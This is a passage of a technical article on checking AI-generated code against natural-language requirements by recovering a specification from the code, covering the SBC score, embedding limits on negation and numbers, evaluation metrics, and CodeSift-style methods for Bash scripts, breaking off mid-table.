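# Checking AI-generated code against its requirements by recovering a specification from the code

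## What it means to check code by recovering its specification

Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, can write software from a request in plain language. Someone then has to check whether the code does what the person asked for. In one family of methods, a model reads the finished code and describes what it does, and a further step compares this description with the original request. A difference in meaning between the two may indicate a fault.

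The *requirement* is the original request, which states in natural language what the code should do. The *recovered specification* is the description that the model writes from the code. Researchers also call it a reverse-generated requirement, an explanation, a lifted specification or an informalization. The term "informalization" comes from work on formal contracts, which state a program's guarantees in a machine-checkable language. In that work, the model reads the contract instead of the code, and the rest of the method is the same.

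### Why a check without a reference is useful

Programmers usually judge code by running tests, which check whether chosen inputs give the expected outputs, or by comparing it with a *reference implementation*, a program they already know to be correct. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* that people who use generated code in practice often have neither. Someone who already had a reference implementation would have little reason to ask a model for another program that does the same thing.

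Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, 50.4% changed no tests. The projects' older tests might still have exercised the new code, so the researchers ran them on the merged pull requests of the projects they could build. The older tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they executed none of the changed lines. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that about 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent was involved. Some of the other 40% presumably needed no new tests.

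Where tests do exist, they cover only the inputs that someone thought of. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The model's changes passed every hidden test on 85.0% of the issues. Auditing models then wrote further tests for each passing change, looking for an input on which it behaved differently from the known correct change. Nearly a third of the passing changes failed these tests, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2% of the 500 issues. The true share of faulty changes could be higher, because an auditor can miss a fault, or lower, because a change may differ from the known correct one on a point that the issue leaves open.

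Running the code can also be a burden. Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* that tests for scripts in Bash, a command language for administering computers, take a lot of work to build because the result depends on the state of the machine. The requirement, however, is nearly always available, since someone had to write it to get the code. The remaining problem is how to compare a text with a program.

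### Two steps in place of one

The simplest way to check code against a requirement is *direct judging*, which means showing a model both together and asking whether they agree. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) ask the model "Does the code meet the requirement?" and, in their simplest version, allow only yes or no. If r is the requirement and c is the code, direct judging is a single function J(r, c) that returns a verdict.

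The method of recovered specifications splits this function into two steps. The *recovery step* computes a text s = R(c) from the code c. The *comparison step* computes the verdict C(r, s) from the requirements r and the recovered text s, and in the strict version it never receives the code. A second model or a formula can do the comparison. *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements* (Ponnusamy, 2025) proposes one such formula, the SBC score.

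Patel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation*, argue for separating recovery from judgement because, in their view, a direct judge has to work out what the code does and assess it at the same time, and misreading the code spoils the assessment. A separate recovery step lets the model concentrate on the code's behaviour. It also leaves a text that a person can read, which helps to locate the mistake when a verdict is wrong.

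*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) withholds the requirement from the recovering model for a different reason. A model that has just read "sort a list" is inclined to find sorting in the code, and it may not follow an instruction to ignore the requirement. Withholding the requirement is called *blind recovery*. In the notation above, R receives only c. If R also received r, the recovered specification could borrow phrases from the requirement that have no basis in the code, and the comparison step would then find agreement that came from the requirement itself.

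Researchers disagree about whether recovery should be blind. Patel and colleagues show the recovering model the task by default, reasoning that knowing what code is for makes it easier to understand. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, try an intermediate approach. Their prompt asks one model, in one reply, to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does and compare the two point by point. The description is a separate step, but it is not blind because the model can see the requirement throughout.

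### Five programs for one requirement

A small example illustrates the difficulties. Suppose a shop owner writes this requirement: "Count the orders above 100 euros, leaving out cancelled ones." Program A, written in Python, meets it. Programs B, C and D are copies of A with the changes shown, and program E does the same work as A in another way.

```python
# Program A
def count_orders(orders):
    n = 0
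    for o in orders:
        if o.total > 100 and not o.cancelled:
            n += 1
    return n

# Program B: the condition is shorter
        if o.total > 100:

# Program C: one more line before n += 1
            log.write(o.customer_name)

# Program D: the comparison sign is different
        if o.total >= 100 and not o.cancelled:

# Program E
def count_orders(orders):
    valid = [o for o in orders if not o.cancelled]
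    return len([o for o in valid if o.total > 100])
```

Program B has a *missing feature*, meaning that the code does not do something the requirement specifies. Program C has *extra behaviour*, meaning that the code does something the requirement neither specifies nor implies. Program D has a changed boundary because it counts an order of exactly 100 euros, when only orders above 100 should count. The step from A to E is a *paraphrase*, a change of wording or form that keeps the meaning.

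Tests can reveal the fault in B only if the test data include a cancelled order above 100 euros, and the fault in D only if they include a live order of exactly 100 euros. No test of the returned number can reveal the fault in C, because the number is right. A careful model might describe the five programs as follows.

| Program | Status | Recovered specification |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | Returns the number of orders that have a total above 100 and are not cancelled. |
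| B | missing feature | Returns the number of orders that have a total above 100. |
| C | extra behaviour | Returns the number of orders that have a total above 100 and are not cancelled. Writes the customer name of each counted order to a log. |
| D | changed boundary | Returns the number of orders that have a total of 100 or more and are not cancelled. |
| E | correct, written differently | Removes the cancelled orders, then returns how many of the rest have a total above 100. |

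Each fault is now visible in plain language, but catching each one requires something different from the comparison step. In B, the comparison has to detect that something is missing. In D, detecting the fault depends entirely on the words "or more". In C, the recovered specification contains a sentence with no counterpart in the requirement, and the comparison has to determine whether it matters. Programs do many things that no requirement mentions, such as creating a counter, and a check that flagged all of them would be useless. Writing customers' names to a log should be flagged, but the requirement doesn't distinguish it from creating a counter, so the comparison has to draw on general knowledge about privacy.

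Correct programs may also be wrongly flagged. The description of E shares little wording with the requirement, so a comparison that relies on wording may report a mismatch. Even A could be flagged, because its code contains the number 100 but no currency. A faithful blind description therefore cannot mention euros, and an overly literal comparison could report them as missing.

Now suppose the recovering model is less precise and describes every program as "counts large orders". This is true of all five programs, but it hides the three faults because it omits the cancelled orders, the log and the boundary. The comparison step receives the same two texts each time, so it has no basis for treating the programs differently. It can pass them all, which lets through B, C and D, or fail them all because the description never mentions cancelled orders, which also rejects A and E. A better comparison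 step cannot help, because the description lacks the information needed to tell the programs apart.

Patel and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that when the method wrongly passed a faulty program, the usual cause was an explanation too general to show a small fault, such as "<=" in place of "<". With more detailed explanations, the comparing model rejected more of the correct programs.

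### The arithmetic of the two steps

Let p be the probability that a fault survives into the recovered specification, and q the probability that the comparison step then detects it. The check catches the fault with probability p × q. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the check catches 81% of faults. If recovery preserves only 60% of changed boundaries, even a perfect comparison catches at most 60% of them. Among the limitations of their method, Vo and colleagues list separately its reliance on a model to describe the code correctly and to match the two descriptions correctly.

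There is no reason to expect p to be the same for all faults. An extra sentence about a log is probably harder to lose than the difference between "above" and "at least". A single detection rate for several kinds of fault therefore depends on the proportion of each kind.

False alarms, by contrast, accumulate over the clauses of a requirement. Suppose a requirement has n clauses and the check wrongly reports a difference on each satisfied clause with probability f. If these mistakes are independent, the probability that a fully correct program receives at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 20 clauses and a false alarm rate of 2% per clause, this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, so the check would reject about a third of correct programs. Reducing that to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.25% per clause.

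Real mistakes may well cluster instead of being independent, as when a model misreads one function and then misreports every clause that depends on it. With the same 2% false-alarm rate per clause, the check could fail anywhere from 2% of correct programs, if all the false alarms fall on the same programs, to 40%, if no program receives more than one.

False alarms also inflate a check's measured detection rate. Suppose a check catches the fault in a faulty program with probability 0.81 and, independently, raises a false alarm elsewhere in the program with probability 0.33. It rejects the program with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.67, or about 87%. If an experiment counts only verdicts, the measured detection rate will be 87%, even though in about 6% of cases the check misses the real fault and rejects the program for the wrong reason. The reason matters as much as the verdict to a programmer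 who has to repair the code.

A longer, more detailed recovered specification raises p because it omits fewer faults, but it also contains more statements that the comparison step can get wrong.

### Measuring the errors

A check can make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* passes code that does not meet the requirement, and a *false rejection* fails code that does. These terms are less ambiguous than the more common "false positive" and "false negative", because researchers disagree on which class is positive. Jin and Chen, like Patel and colleagues, treat correct code as positive, so a false rejection is a false negative. Valentin and colleagues instead call a false rejection a false positive.

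The confusion can make opposite results look alike. In 2026, Jin and Chen tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found mostly false negatives, meaning that the models rejected correct code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) also found mostly false negatives when 14 models had to decide whether programs satisfied given properties, with 1,069 false negatives against 148 false positives. In that paper, however, a false negative meant that a model approved a program that violated the property.

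The common summary measures have the same problem. If a check accepts 76 of 80 correct programs and rejects 12 of 20 faulty ones, it makes 4 false rejections and 8 false acceptances.

| Measure | Definition | Correct code as positive | Faulty code as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 88% | 88% |
| Precision | of the programs the check labels positive, the share that really are | 76/84 = 90% | 12/16 = 75% |
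| Recall | of the programs that really are positive, the share the check labels so | 76/80 = 95% | 12/20 = 60% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision P and recall R: 2PR/(P + R) | 93% | 67% |
| Macro recall | plain average of the recalls of the two classes | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The same verdicts give an F1 of 93% or 67%, depending only on whether correct or faulty code is labelled positive. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* warns of this asymmetry. On these 100 programs, a check that accepts every program without examining it scores an F1 of 89% if correct code is positive and 0 if faulty code is. Its accuracy is still 80%, because 80 of the programs are correct.

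Such a check scores 50% on macro recall, the same as guessing, because macro recall averages its 100% recall on correct code with its 0% recall on faulty code. As *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains, macro recall also does not depend on how common each class is, but precision does. Jin and Chen pair every correct program with a faulty one. On a set with equal numbers of each, the check above would be right in 92% of its rejections, compared with 75% among the 100 programs. A programmer whose code is mostly correct should expect 75% or lower.

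### Agreement between two texts

All of these measures assume that the requirement is correct. The check compares a requirement that a person wrote with a specification that a model wrote from the code. If the person asked for the wrong thing and the code does it, the two agree and the code passes. *WiseSpec* (2026) starts from the observation that ambiguous, incomplete or incorrect requirements lead to errors in the code. Ma and colleagues accept the same limit for formal specifications, because no proof can guarantee that a specification matches what people informally meant.

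Amster and colleagues relate this to software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification (building the product right) and validation (building the right product). Comparing a recovered specification with a requirement is a form of verification. If the two disagree, the comparison doesn't establish which one is wrong. One group of cases in their test set was made by *mutation*, a small deliberate change to code or text used to test whether a check detects it. In that group, the mutation damages the requirement and leaves the contract sound. The right verdict is still that the two disagree, and a person has to decide which to correct.

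The orders example has the same weakness. If the shop owner wrote "above 100 euros" but meant to include orders of exactly 100, program D does what the owner wanted and program A does not. Even a check that worked perfectly would pass A and fail D.

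## The SBC score: comparing two texts by similarity and keywords

The SBC score, which Ponnusamy proposed in February 2025, carries out the comparison step with a formula. The model that wrote the code also writes the recovered specification, and the formula turns this text and the requirement into one number. The letters stand for semantic similarity, BLEU and completeness:

SBC = 0.7 × semantic similarity + 0.1 × BLEU + 0.2 × completeness

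A higher total should indicate a closer match. The program also lists the keywords found in only one of the two texts. Ponnusamy reads missing keywords as signs of features the code lacks, and extra ones as signs of hallucination, where the model made something up. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a large survey of code models, lists the score among its methods for evaluating generated code.

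### The three terms

Semantic similarity relies on *sentence embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a fixed number of coordinates, and its training moves texts with related meanings towards nearby positions. Ponnusamy uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021 that gives every text 384 coordinates. *Cosine similarity* then measures the angle between two such lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

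The numerator multiplies the lists coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and score 0. Because the score is one number for the whole text, a low value doesn't show where the two texts differ.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares a program's translation with a human one. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With equal weights and the usual maximum of four words, the formula in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) becomes

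BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the reference text, p₂ is the same share for pairs of words, and so on. BP is a brevity penalty that keeps very short texts from scoring well. It equals 1 if the new text is longer than the reference and exp(1 − reference length / new length) otherwise, so for a text half as long as the reference, it multiplies the score by 0.37.

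A good paraphrase can score very low on BLEU. In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (2024), people rated code comments written by a GPT model against the programmers' own. Of the examples it discusses, the comment rated best had the lowest BLEU score, 7.21%. Ponnusamy considers BLEU less reliable for long texts and therefore gives it the smallest weight.

The completeness term uses keywords, which a language-processing tool extracts from each text by picking out nouns, verbs and proper nouns. Let m be the number of keywords that occur only in the requirement, e the number that occur only in the recovered specification, and k the number they share. There are then m + e + k different keywords in all, and the term is

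completeness = 1 − (m + e) / (m + e + k) = k / (m + e + k)

Completeness is the number of keywords the two texts share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both, a ratio known as *Jaccard similarity*. Swapping the texts doesn't change it. If a requirement has ten keywords and the recovered specification contains only eight of them, completeness is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the requirement has eight keywords and the recovered specification repeats them all and adds two. The code may do too little in the first case and too much in the second, but only the keyword lists show which case applies.

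### One scored requirement

Question 86 in Ponnusamy's data asks for an API, an interface that other programs can call, that calculates the area of a circle from its radius. The model DeepSeek Coder wrote the code and the recovered specification, which received these values:

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 0.7811 | 0.7 | 0.5468 |
| BLEU | 0.1241 | 0.1 | 0.0124 |
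| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0600 |
| Total | | | 0.6192 |

The program lists 9 missing and 12 extra keywords. A completeness of 0.3 therefore implies 30 keywords in all, 9 of them shared by the two texts.

The extra keywords are "contain", "json", "query", "value", "allow", "response", "get", "user", "field", "provide", "endpoint" and "name". None of them points to behaviour that would surprise someone who had asked for a web API. They describe how the API receives a number and sends one back, which the requirement leaves to the programmer. Three of the missing keywords, "create", "give" and "api", are also matters of wording. The other six, which include "formula", "r²", "=" and "*", appear to be pieces of the formula for the area. A programmer would probably most like to know whether the code uses the right formula, but these pieces have no more weight in the score than "create".

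If one of the 9 shared keywords disappeared from the recovered specification, completeness would fall from 9/30 to 8/30 and the SBC score by 0.2/30, or about 0.007. The 21 unmatched keywords lower the score by 0.14. At least 15 of them reflect wording or ordinary detail, yet those 15 lower it by 0.10, as much as losing 15 keywords that matter would. One more extra keyword would lower the score by about 0.002, because it would only raise the total from 30 to 31.

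A faithful description also loses points on the other two terms. Another requirement in the data is for an API that takes an amount of money and a target currency and returns the converted amount, using predefined exchange rates. The recovered specification contains all of this, partly in the same words, and adds only that the input arrives as query parameters and the output is in JSON, a common data format. Its semantic similarity is 0.8672, its BLEU 0.3242 and its completeness 0.5417. The formula combines these into a score of 0.7478, about a quarter below the maximum, although the two texts don't contradict each other.

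### The keyword term on the five order-counting programs

The five programs that count a shop's orders are small enough to score by hand. The requirement is "Count the orders above 100 euros, leaving out cancelled ones". Its keywords are count, order, euro, leave and cancel, if we reduce each word to its base form, treat "cancelled" as a form of the verb and ignore the stand-in word "ones". The same rules give the following results for the five recovered specifications.

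| Program | Keywords in the recovered specification | Shared / all | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | return, number, order, have, total, cancel | 2/9 | 0.22 |
| B, missing feature | return, number, order, have, total | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| C, extra behaviour | those of A, and write, customer, name, count, log | 3/13 | 0.23 |
| D, changed boundary | those of A | 2/9 | 0.22 |
| E, correct, written differently | remove, cancel, order, return, rest, have, total | 2/10 | 0.20 |

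Program C, which writes customers' names to a log, scores highest of the five. The sentence about the log happens to contain the phrase "counted order", and "count" is one of the requirement's keywords. Program D mistakenly counts orders of exactly 100 euros but ties with the correct program A, because "above" and "or more" are neither nouns nor verbs. Program E is correct but scores below both C and D. Only B's score differs from A's in the right direction, and the difference is 0.022 after weighting.

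The word "not" and the number 100 aren't keywords either, so a program that counted only the cancelled orders, or only those above 1,000 euros, would have the same keywords as A.

BLEU is zero for all five descriptions unless the software replaces zeros with small positive numbers. The formula multiplies the shares of a description's single words, word pairs, and runs of three and four words that also appear in the requirement. None of the descriptions shares a run of three words with the requirement. Program A's description shares five of its fifteen words and one of its fourteen word pairs ("above 100").

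The SBC scores of A and D therefore differ only by 0.7 times the difference between their cosine similarities. The score can distinguish A from D only if the embedding model separates "above 100" from "100 or more".

### Negation, roles and numbers in sentence embeddings

Embedding models are good at recognising that two texts share a topic. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), research on textual similarity also usually defines similarity mainly by topic and leaves out negation. A requirement and a program's description nearly always share a topic, even when the program is faulty.

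*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports two comparisons made with an embedding model called SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence announcing additional funding for a grant programme gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives a higher similarity, 0.98, even though it reverses the meaning.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers' software parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and generates a new sentence from it. They then tested whether an embedding model rates the original as more similar to a true paraphrase or to the altered sentence. Across 29 models, the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when the change replaced a word with its opposite, 29% when the change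 was a negation, 21% when it swapped the roles of two participants and 10% when it removed a detail.

The last figure is weak evidence that missing features can be detected, because Li and colleagues kept only those altered sentences that a checking model confidently classed as contradicting the original. Leaving out a detail usually makes a sentence vaguer without contradicting anything, so most ordinary omissions were probably excluded from the test.

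Swapped roles matter in software too. One requirement in Ponnusamy's data specifies a data model in which each supplier can provide multiple products. If the code instead lets each product have multiple suppliers, and the recovered specification describes this accurately, the keywords stay the same, so detecting the reversal depends on the embedding model.

Models did worse when the true paraphrase differed more from the original in wording. Li and colleagues did not test all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but they tested the larger all-MiniLM-L12-v2. On a combined measure with a maximum of 1, it scored 0.92 on paraphrases that reuse most of the original words and 0.56 on more freely worded paraphrases by ChatGPT. Recovered specifications are likely to resemble the freer paraphrases, since the model that recovers them works from the code and may not have access to the requirement's wording.

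In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model that the SBC score uses, distinguishes numbers. They wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and paired each with two answers that differ only in a number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The embedding of the question should be closer to that of the answer that satisfies it. This happened in 50.6% of cases, which is no better than chance. They repeated the test with 17 other number formats, such as decimals and percentages, and the results stayed between 49.0% and 52.5%.

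The 13 embedding models in the study averaged 54%. Those built on large language models did somewhat better than the small ones, and the best result was 74.2%, for NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. The scores are low partly because the number affects the embedding much less than the rest of the sentence does. When Deng and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to embed two versions of a sentence about a shareholding, with numbers that differed by one, the cosine similarity was close to 1. Most models improved when the question was shortened to something like "Which number is above 200?" Software requirements are usually longer than the sentences in this study, and changing a boundary makes a smaller difference than changing 20% to 5%.

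### Why one threshold does not work

Despite these results, embeddings do contain some information about negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates changes in meaning from changes in wording, which earlier tests had mixed up. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the study's texts, word overlap with the original, measured as Jaccard similarity, was about 72% for a reversal and about 6% for a full restatement. An ordinary test therefore compares reversals in nearly identical wording with restatements in new wording, and embeddings fail it badly.

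Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, so good embeddings carry some of the needed information. A check with a fixed threshold has trouble using it, because the best cosine cut-off between agreement and disagreement depends on how much wording the two texts share. The median shift in that cut-off between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs was 0.264. This equals 0.18 SBC points, nearly twice the gap between Ponnusamy's proposed thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65.

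A deployed system compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm when their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias tested it with 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, for example by negating an instruction, altering a quantity or weakening "must" to "should". It raised no alarm, and the lowest similarity was 0.832. Multiplied by SBC's similarity weight of 0.7, that is 0.58, so if all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produced similar values, all 56 rewrites would pass an SBC threshold of 0.55 even if BLEU and completeness added nothing. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Its similarity of 0.9608 would contribute 0.67, enough to pass a threshold of 0.65 as well.

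The other two terms of the SBC score probably don't make up for the weakness of the first. Frias tried almost the same combination, a rule fitted to the cosine similarity and the Jaccard similarity of the words. Its balanced accuracy (another name for macro recall) was 0.750 on texts from the same project and 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session, where 0.5 is chance. In the same-project texts, the rewrites that broke the meaning shared more words with the originals than the faithful rewrites did. The SBC score rises with every shared word, so on such texts its keyword term would have been higher for the rewrites that broke the meaning.

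These experiments are small, with ten pairs of texts per condition and labels from one annotator. They also test edited instructions, whereas a recovered specification is a new text that a model has written from code. A fault in the code doesn't make the specification's wording more like the requirement's. The comparison of effect sizes still applies, though. Word choice can change the score by a tenth or more, and the effect of a small fault has to be distinguishable from that variation.

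### The experiment and its missing comparison

Ponnusamy compiled 90 new requirements, because existing ones might have been in the models' training data. They cover user interfaces in React and Angular, data models in SQL, and program logic in .NET, Node.js, Quarkus and Spring Boot. Four open models wrote the code: Code Llama 13B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B from 2023, and Codestral 22B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B from 2024. All were quantised (compressed to about four or five bits per parameter to save memory), and all are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model wrote code for every requirement three times, giving 1,080 scored programs. The temperature was set to zero, so each model always picked its most probable next word and repeated runs should differ little.

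To compare the models, Ponnusamy kept the highest of the three scores for each requirement, which hides any drop between runs. The four models' curves lay close together and rose and fell on the same requirements. Ponnusamy concludes that the models performed similarly. They may have, but the same pattern would appear if the score depended mostly on how a requirement was worded, such as whether it contained formulas or example values that a description of code would be unlikely to repeat.

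The two thresholds come from reading the recovered specifications. Ponnusamy found those scoring above 0.55 to be of high quality and easy to interpret, and those above 0.65 to be very close in meaning to the requirements. Nobody ran tests on the 1,080 programs or asked programmers to judge them, so the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at either threshold are unknown. Ponnusamy leaves the comparison with human judgement to future work.

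Using the same model to write the code and describe it can also hide errors. If a model misreads "above 100" as including 100, it may write `>=` and then describe `>=` as "above". The recovered specification then agrees with the requirement even though the code does not. A different model might make the same mistake when describing the code, but it would not be certain to.

Two other studies come closer to a validation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write programs from short specifications and then describe those programs. People judged whether each description matched its program. For the 117 programs that passed all their tests, the researchers correlated these judgements with several scores of the similarity between the description and the original specification. The correlation was 0.285 for BLEU and 0.381 for BERTScore, which compares texts through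 embeddings of their individual words. It was 0.500 for a method that regenerates a program from the description and compares test outputs. Because this comparison covered only programs that passed their tests, it shows how text scores respond to good and bad descriptions of apparently correct code, but not how they respond to faulty code.

Bhardwaj's *Evaluating Functional Correctness via Comparisons of a Code Summary to Natural Language*, a student project from about the end of 2023, did look at faulty code. Versions of CodeT5, a small model from 2021, wrote and summarised 25 programs for each of two tasks. A summary passed if its cosine similarity to the request was at least 0.75. On one task, 5 of the 25 programs failed their tests. The similarity check accepted all 5 of these and rejected 5 of the 20 that worked. Rejecting 5 of the 25 programs at random would also miss all the faulty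 ones 29% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that the check was worse than guessing. On the other task, every program passed both its tests and the similarity check, so there were no faulty programs to detect.

Some evidence supports using text similarity. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) uses it to measure how well models preserve content when they translate or transform it repeatedly. For translation, scores based on BLEU and on embeddings both correlated well with established benchmark results, and BLEU was surprisingly useful for programs too. The suggested explanation is that the programs in this test either worked fully, differed entirely or did not run at all, and differences that large show up in the wording. The correlations also concern the ranking of models, where errors on individual texts can average out, but someone checking one program needs a verdict on that program.

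Code review research has the same gap. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) points out that similarity between sentences means different things in different fields, and that no data exist for testing whether embedding scores capture similarity between review comments. The 90 requirements could have become such a dataset for comparing requirements with recovered specifications if each generated program had come with a verdict on its correctness.

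### Feedback for junior developers

Ponnusamy's main argument for the method is practical. Experienced developers can spot errors by reading generated code, but junior developers may overlook a missing function or faulty logic. If a coding assistant returned the recovered specification, the keyword lists and the score with the code, developers could judge whether the code fits the requirement without inspecting the code.

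The recovered specification is the strongest part of this proposal. A junior developer who reads "a total of 100 or more" next to the requirement "above 100" has a fair chance of noticing the difference, even without knowing Python. This still depends on the model having described the code correctly, which a reader can't check without looking at the code.

The keyword lists are somewhat useful as pointers. For program C, the extra words would include "log", "customer" and "name", and most people would want to know why a program that counts orders deals with customers' names. For program B, the missing words are "count", "euro", "leave" and "cancel". Only "cancel" indicates the fault, since the other three would also be missing for the correct program E. Picking out the right word takes some of the experience that the method is supposed to replace. For program D, both lists are the same as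 for program A.

The score itself is the least useful part of the result to show a developer. A total of 0.62 looks like a grade for the program, and a beginner is more likely than an expert to mistake it for one. Instead of the number, an assistant could show the two texts side by side with the unmatched keywords highlighted, and the developer would lose very little.

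## Matching lists of functions in both directions for Bash scripts

The SBC score compares two texts mainly by topic and wording. A language model can instead compare them by meaning, and it can be asked separately what the code lacks and what it adds. Researchers at IBM developed methods of this kind for Bash scripts that fix faults in running computer systems. Testing such a script by running it can be risky. In *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2024) ran generated commands in an isolated container, partly because a model occasionally proposed deleting a user account or a whole directory.

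### CodeSift: one question about agreement, one about differences

The earlier method, from *CodeSift* (Aggarwal, Paulovicks and colleagues, 2024), starts with a syntax check and then gives one model three prompts. The first has the model describe the code's purpose and logic. The second has it judge, from this description and the task, whether the code achieves the task's goal. The third has it list any differences between the description and the task. The code passes only if the model judges that it achieves the goal and finds no differences.

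Aggarwal and colleagues use two comparison prompts because a model asked to look for agreement focuses on what the texts share and sometimes misses small differences. Requiring code to pass both prompts is stricter than using the second alone, so it can only reduce false acceptances and add false rejections.

Whether the stricter check is more accurate depends on how much of the code is faulty. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023, as judges of Python and Bash programs written by Mistral 7B and three other models of that period. The agreement prompt alone was more accurate than the pair in all six comparisons on programs by GPT-3.5, the strongest writer, but less accurate in all six on programs by the much weaker Mistral 7B. On 1,000 Bash scripts by Code Llama 34B, the agreement prompt alone was more accurate with every judge, though only by 67.6%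 to 67.1% with Mistral 7B.

The published examples include errors in both the recovery step and the comparison step. In one, the model described a correct program for the area of a triangle as computing the area of a rectangle, so the check rejected it. In another, the task was to copy text files from `dir1` to `dir2` in the current directory. The script used `/dir1` and `/dir2`, and the leading slash makes Bash look at the top of the file system instead. The recovered description included both slashes, so the error was still visible, but the comparison step passed the script.

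Three experts who reviewed 105 results agreed with 78% of the descriptions and 83% of the verdicts. In a later, less favourable test, *ScriptSmith* (Aggarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) applied CodeSift to 153 scripts written by Llama 3 70B. Experts judged 88 of them less than fully correct. CodeSift's verdicts matched the experts' in 61% of cases with Llama 3 8B as judge and 54% with Llama 3 70B, while rejecting every script would have matched them in 58%. Llama 3 8B caught 38 of the 88 faulty scripts, so most of its errors were false acceptances.

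### Extracting two lists and comparing them

In 2025, Vo and colleagues changed what the model compares. Their main method, *bidirectional functionality matching*, also breaks the requirement into parts:

1. A model extracts the required functions from the requirement.
2. A model writes a comprehensive description of the script's functions. In the published algorithm this step receives only the script, so the recovery is blind.
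3. A model compares the description with the required functions and returns a yes or no, with a reason.

Their worked example asks for a script that identifies the group owning the most files under `/home`, the directory that holds users' files. (A group is a set of user accounts that share permissions.) The two lists, shortened and lined up, look like this:

| Extracted from the requirement | Described from the script |
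|---|---|
| Check that `/home` exists | Checks that `/home` exists |
| List all files under it | Finds all files |
| Extract the group of each file | Reads the group of each file |
| Count the files of each group | Counts and sorts the groups |
| | Stops with a message if there are no files |
| Identify the group with the highest count | Takes the group at the top |
| | Prints the group's name and its number of files |

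The method passes the script, which seems right. However, the first required function, a check that `/home` exists, doesn't come from the requirement, and a script without it could still give the right answer. A strict comparison against the extracted list would reject that script for lacking a function that the extraction step had added. Errors can therefore enter during extraction as well as during recovery and comparison.

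The extracted list also describes a procedure. Another correct script might go through the groups one by one and count each group's files, without listing all files first. To accept that script, the comparison has to treat different steps that lead to the same result as equivalent. Breaking the requirement into outcomes instead of steps would probably make the method less sensitive to such differences.

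The second method of Vo and colleagues translates the script into *pseudocode*, which keeps the structure of a program but replaces the exact syntax with ordinary words. A model then checks whether the pseudocode covers the required functions. The translation is meant to keep Bash's complicated syntax from interfering with the comparison.

That syntax sometimes contains the fault. In the 2024 paper, Vo and colleagues discuss a command that should list files in ascending order of size:

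```bash
ls -lh *.dat | sort -k5
```

The option `-h` prints sizes in a readable form such as "1.1K", which `sort` then puts in the wrong order. Pseudocode such as "LIST the files with their sizes, SORT by size" would look correct. The two lists of functions would also match, because the script contains every required step and no unrequested steps.

### What each direction tests

Let Q be the set of required functions and D the set of described ones. The forward check searches D for a function that fulfils each item in Q. An item in Q without a match is a missing feature. The reverse check tests whether Q requires or implies each item in D. An item in D that is neither required nor implied is extra behaviour. The SBC keyword lists are meant to separate missing features from extra behaviour using single words.

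Applied strictly to the recovered specifications of the five order-counting programs, the two directions give these results:

| Program | Forward: is every required function described? | Reverse: is every described function required or implied? |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | yes | yes |
| B, missing feature | no, nothing leaves out cancelled orders | yes |
| C, extra behaviour | yes | no, it logs customers' names |
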